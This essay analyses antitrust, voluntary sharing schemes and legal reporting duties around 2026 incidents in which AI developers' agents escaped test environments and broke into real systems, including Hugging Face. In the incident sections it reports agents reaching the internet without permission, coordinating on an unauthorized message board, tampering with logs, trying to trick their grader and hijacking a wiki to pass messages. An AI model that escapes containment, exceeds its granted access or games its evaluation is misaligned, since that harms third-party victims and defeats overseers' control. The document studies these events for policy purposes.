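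The 2015 Act's antitrust exemption covers only part of what the Forum's members share. An attacker's network address should qualify as a cyber threat indicator, but a finding that a new model can help design a pathogen probably doesn't, because it doesn't describe an unauthorized effort against a computer system. Such findings are also the most commercially sensitive of the three categories, because competitors can learn from them how advanced an unreleased product is.

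The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidance on working with competitors in December 2024, three months before the Forum's members signed their agreement. In 2026 the agencies asked for comments on new guidelines. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) urged them to restore a "safe harbor", a category of cooperation they would not normally challenge, for groups with up to 20% of a market. That would do little for the Forum, whose members include most of the leading American developers. ICLE's separate proposal for a safe harbor covering shared cyber threat intelligence would be more useful, though it might not cover information about capabilities of concern.

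ICLE also cites Bloomberg's reporting that the companies fighting distillation were unsure what they could lawfully tell one another. The legal risk depends partly on how they act on what they share. A company that receives a list of suspicious accounts and decides for itself whether to block them is acting independently, but a court might see a boycott if the companies agree to block the same customers. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on antitrust and export controls, and said it would be especially valuable for distillation.

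Coordination among developers became politically harder in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive called for rivals to be allowed to coordinate a slower pace of AI development. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation, according to Godoy's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026). Six days later, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit over an alleged slowdown. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* showed that others in the administration shared Ferguson's opposition.

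These disputes concern slowdowns, and sharing a jailbreak doesn't restrict any company's output. But three of the four companies in the lawsuit belong to the Forum, and if one member warned the others about a dangerous capability and they then delayed their models, a plaintiff might argue that they had agreed to wait. Members' lawyers therefore have a reason to keep release dates out of the channel, even when a date would help others judge how urgent a warning is.

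Guidance seems more attainable than an exemption. Ferguson dissented when the FTC withdrew the old guidelines. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a November collection of expert views on coordinated slowdowns, most contributors rejected an exemption but saw value in guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies how it views a specific plan. One asked for prompt replies. The Forum could not wait for a letter each time a member found a jailbreak, so a useful review would need to cover the channel's standing rules, including what members may say about models they have not released.

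## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents and the channels that cover them

Between July and September 2026, AI developers disclosed five break-ins that test these arrangements in practice. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organizations' systems in four separate incidents. Both developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum and helped CISA write its playbook, but their published accounts do not mention a report to the JCDC, a submission to MITRE or a warning through the Forum. They contacted victims, software makers and some governments directly, and told everyone else through their own websites.

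### How the Hugging Face break-in came to light

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards off. The models ran as many separate agents, which escaped a closed test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems to look for answers to the test. The research groups METR and Redwood Research later investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes their finding that about 1,200 agents used a message board that OpenAI had not authorized. About 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local.

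Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An OpenAI team notices agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | That team |
| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to the message board; they advise that the test can continue | OpenAI's responders |
| July 5–6 | Responders find signs that an intruder controls an internal server; OpenAI reports a flaw to the software's maker, JFrog | OpenAI and JFrog |
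| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, within days |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in | The public, but not whose agents they were |
| July 19 | An alert about other activity prompts OpenAI to investigate | OpenAI |
| July 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence and find the connection | Both companies |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

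The victim, Hugging Face, therefore went public first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system and said the company had told law enforcement, but the company did not know which model the agents used. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data.

The two companies made the connection through a direct exchange. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. If it had sent that address to CISA when it announced the break-in, CISA could have asked OpenAI about it up to four days sooner. Those days mattered because agents took control of more of OpenAI's own research systems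 on July 19. CISA would have had to act within hours to save that much time, though, and critics of its parent department have complained of delays lasting weeks.

OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the earlier signals could have triggered a faster response. In early July, its incident response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the message board. An outside channel could have done little to help, since a company cannot share a pattern it has not recognized. OpenAI did report the server flaw to JFrog within about a day of finding the intrusion. But a vulnerability report describes the flaw, so the report gave other AI developers no reason to check their own test environments.

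After July 21, those directly affected got information faster than the rest of the industry. OpenAI (2026) worked with Hugging Face on the investigation and notified the owners of other services where agents had used exposed passwords or keys. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives were publicly demanding more details, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about the incident. Through a confidential channel, OpenAI could have given other developers a preliminary account that it was not ready to publish.

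The independent investigation only partly checks OpenAI's version of events. Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded. They studied the agents' behavior closely, but the evidence about what OpenAI's managers knew in May and June still comes mainly from the company itself.

### How Anthropic's four incidents came to light

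All four of Anthropic's incidents happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside company, Irregular. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the models attacked real targets.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began reviewing its tests on July 23 in response to OpenAI's announcement two days earlier. By the next day, staff had found three incidents, the earliest from April. They notified Irregular and began contacting the victims on July 27, and published their account on July 30. By then, Anthropic had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

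The first search missed the records of the fourth incident, which happened in January. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, and Anthropic disclosed the incident on September 9. By then it had searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious.

The longest delay in these incidents came before the developer knew about them. Anthropic took months to discover its models' break-ins, then about six days to publish the first three. OpenAI published a day after making the connection. A legal deadline that runs from discovery would have changed little in those four cases. Better monitoring or an earlier warning from someone else would have made more difference.

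Anthropic's review is the best evidence in these cases that sharing an incident can be useful. Another company's public post prompted the review, and within a day Anthropic found three victims to notify. If OpenAI had told other members of the Frontier Model Forum in late May that its agents were getting onto the internet, Anthropic might have found its April incidents two months earlier. But the public post also reached companies such as Irregular, which run many of these tests and are outside the Forum.

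Anthropic shared some useful information privately after one incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI and 15 real systems ran it. PyPI's own security systems removed the package after about an hour, and Anthropic later gave PyPI's staff technical indicators of the attack. Anthropic left the victims' names out of its public account, which shows that a company can protect victims' identities without MITRE or CISA as an intermediary.

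Early accounts can be wrong about the cause. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model's behavior departs from what its developer intends. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real. It regretted its earlier claims about what Claude believed, which it had based on the model's own statements while trying to disclose quickly. This supports the Forum's concern about deadlines that force companies to explain an incident too soon. A first notice limited to dates, victims and technical signs would have needed much less correction.

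Testers can also report incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, which the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on August 4. Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

Governments also heard privately about the developers' incidents. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. Those authorities may have included CISA. The clearest record of a confidential notice is in a news article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, which quotes a European Commission official who said on July 31 that both developers had informed the Commission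 before their incidents became public. If so, OpenAI told the Commission within about a day of linking its agents to the Hugging Face incident.

### The Hugging Face case under the voluntary schemes

Hugging Face and OpenAI could each have reported the same break-in, but the two reports would have fitted the schemes differently.

CISA's playbook covers events that endanger an AI system, so the AI is the victim. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, a talk at NIST's May workshop, Nelson (2026) pointed out that AI can have other roles. It can deceive people, which falls outside the definition that NIST shares with the playbook, or be a "force-multiplier" that runs a whole campaign for an attacker. The Hugging Face case comes closest to the last role, but the agents were not working for an attacker. Nelson's list of roles, presented two months before the break-in,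 therefore had no obvious place for the case, although the list was meant to go beyond the playbook's definition.

This gap would have mattered little for Hugging Face. Its dataset servers might not count as an AI system, but CISA also accepts reports of ordinary intrusions. The company could have completed most of the checklist, because its staff had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events and identified signs of it that other defenders could search for. It would have had to leave the attacker's identity blank.

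OpenAI's report would have been harder to fit. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's research systems probably meets the definition, since it endangered systems that OpenAI was using to run and test AI. The damage at Hugging Face fits it less well, because OpenAI's AI caused it. Other developers would most want to know what task the agents had, which safeguards were off and how the agents worked together. OpenAI could have put this in the general description, but it would have left most of the attribution part blank. According to Johnson, CISA and its partner agencies acknowledged in their October guidance that these incidents raise "novel considerations for incident prevention, response, and reporting".

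MITRE's scheme has the wider scope. MITRE invited organizations to share "attacks or accidents", so Hugging Face could have submitted an attack and OpenAI an accident. Unless MITRE noticed that both reports described the same event, its trend charts would have counted it twice. The record format is a bigger problem, because it has places for the affected AI component and for the attacker, and OpenAI's model was arguably both. The underlying STIX standard also defines a threat actor as a person, group or organization with malicious intent, which doesn't cover an agent trying to pass a test.

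Anonymity would not have worked for Hugging Face either, because it had already announced the attack. It would have been more useful to the organizations that Anthropic's models attacked, whose names are still private. But the two that Anthropic contacted first could not have reported anything until Anthropic told them. When victims do not notice an intrusion, only the developer can start sharing information about it, and leading developers are mostly absent from MITRE's project.

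The Frontier Model Forum's agreement fits OpenAI's side best because it also covers dangerous capabilities such as hacking without human direction, but Hugging Face is not a member. In May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI project used exposed Hugging Face account keys to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July break-in, but Hugging Face would still have benefited most from an early warning.

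The 2015 Act would probably have protected much of what either company shared through CISA. The agents' entry into Hugging Face was unauthorized whatever their purpose, so a description of how they got in should qualify as a cyber threat indicator. The case for protecting OpenAI's account of its training is weaker. Other developers could learn from the fact that OpenAI had trained its internal research model to be highly persistent, but that fact does not describe a flaw in a computer system or a method of breaking into one.

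### Reporting duties in California and the European Union

California and the EU already require AI developers to report some incidents. California's requirement is in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's text. The EU's requirement is in Article 55 of its AI Act, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the article.

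| | SB 53 | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of the most computationally intensive models | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident", which usually requires death, injury or catastrophic harm | A "serious incident", with no clear threshold for these models |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay" |
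| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from the state's public records law; the state may pass reports to other agencies | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information; a report is not an admission of wrongdoing |

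Jonathan Snow of the state Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53 to apply, Mission Local reported. Nobody was hurt, and the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

However, one of the law's four triggers requires no harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, except in evaluations designed to elicit that deception. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running, but that test was designed to measure hacking. METR and Redwood found that agents had tried to tamper with logs and to trick the program that scored them. The state could have argued that this counted as deceiving the developer, but it would also have had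 to show the increase in catastrophic risk. Snow does not address this point in the quoted remarks.

A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a reasonable aim, but the first widely known break-in by a developer's own agents was not a routine incident. OpenAI now wants the law strengthened, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Even if the law had applied, OpenAI could have waited until August 4 to report what it discovered on July 20, and by then the break-in was already widely known.

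SB 53 also creates a less-noticed confidential channel. Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally to the state, normally every three months. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the state's submissions page, accepts these summaries as well as incident reports from developers and the public. An escape during testing might appear in such a summary without qualifying as an incident. From 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual report with anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Neither MITRE nor CISA has committed to publishing a similar report on AI incidents.

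The EU's threshold is less definite. For high-risk AI systems, which fall under a separate duty, a serious incident must lead directly or indirectly to one of four outcomes, according to Freshfields. One is death or serious harm to someone's health, and the others involve critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, and property or the environment. The Commission's draft guidance on these outcomes does not cover reports about general-purpose models under Article 55. The Commission published a template for those reports on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, but the template does not settle whether a company must report an incident.

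Lawyers disagree about the Hugging Face case. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. They note that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office. Euronews (2026), in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, raises the question of whether the Act applies at all to models that escape during testing.

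Two other OpenAI incidents show how uneven reporting can be under a vague rule. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. OpenAI eventually filed a report, but a Commission spokesperson would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. When Euractiv published *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* in September, the AI Office knew of the other incident, called "RubyGems", and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. The spokespeople's answers also show that EU officials do not always keep confidential whether a company has filed.

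The EU can demand more information from AI companies, but MITRE and CISA cannot. CISA can ask for the same information under its playbook, but companies are free to ignore the request. The EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2 and sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which retells the Euronews report, adds that these requests concerned the Hugging Face case and Anthropic's first three incidents. The office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

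### What ISO/IEC 25870 would add

A draft international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, would give those reporting an AI incident a common way to describe it, whichever body receives the report. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, had drawn up a framework of 29 items of information for such reports, and in spring 2025 it asked the international standards committee for AI to turn the framework into a standard. According to *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, a presentation to NIST's May workshop by Garris, the project's editor, the draft had 36 items, which remain compatible with the OECD's.

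The draft defines an AI incident as an event associated with an AI system that "results or can result in harm". The event need not involve an attacker or an AI system as the victim, and it can occur at any stage of a system's life, including testing before release. The Hugging Face break-in clearly meets this definition. The definition also includes near misses, so it covers what OpenAI's staff saw in May, when agents reached the internet without permission. Neither SB 53's usual triggers nor the EU's list for high-risk systems would cover an escape that had not yet hurt anyone.

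The 36 items fall into five categories: administrative details, the incident, the AI system, analysis, and other matters. The incident category is the largest because it describes the harm. In a report on the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could describe its models under the AI system and the stolen data under the incident, without classifying the models as victims or attackers. Hugging Face could use the same items in its own report, which would make the two reports easier to match. The bank could also use them to report its biased credit model.

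Defenders would still need the technical signs of an attack, which CISA and MITRE ask for. Garris presents the standard as a complement to other reporting formats. His team compared it with the CVE list, ATLAS, SB 53, the EU AI Act and several systems for medical devices and consumer products, but his list did not include CISA's playbook or MITRE's confidential incident record. Without a comparison, a company reporting to both a regulator and the JCDC might have to describe the same incident twice in different terms.

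The standard also leaves the most disputed questions to others: who must report an incident, when, and to whom, and who should run the system that receives the report. In May it was still an early working draft, with a target date of October 2027.
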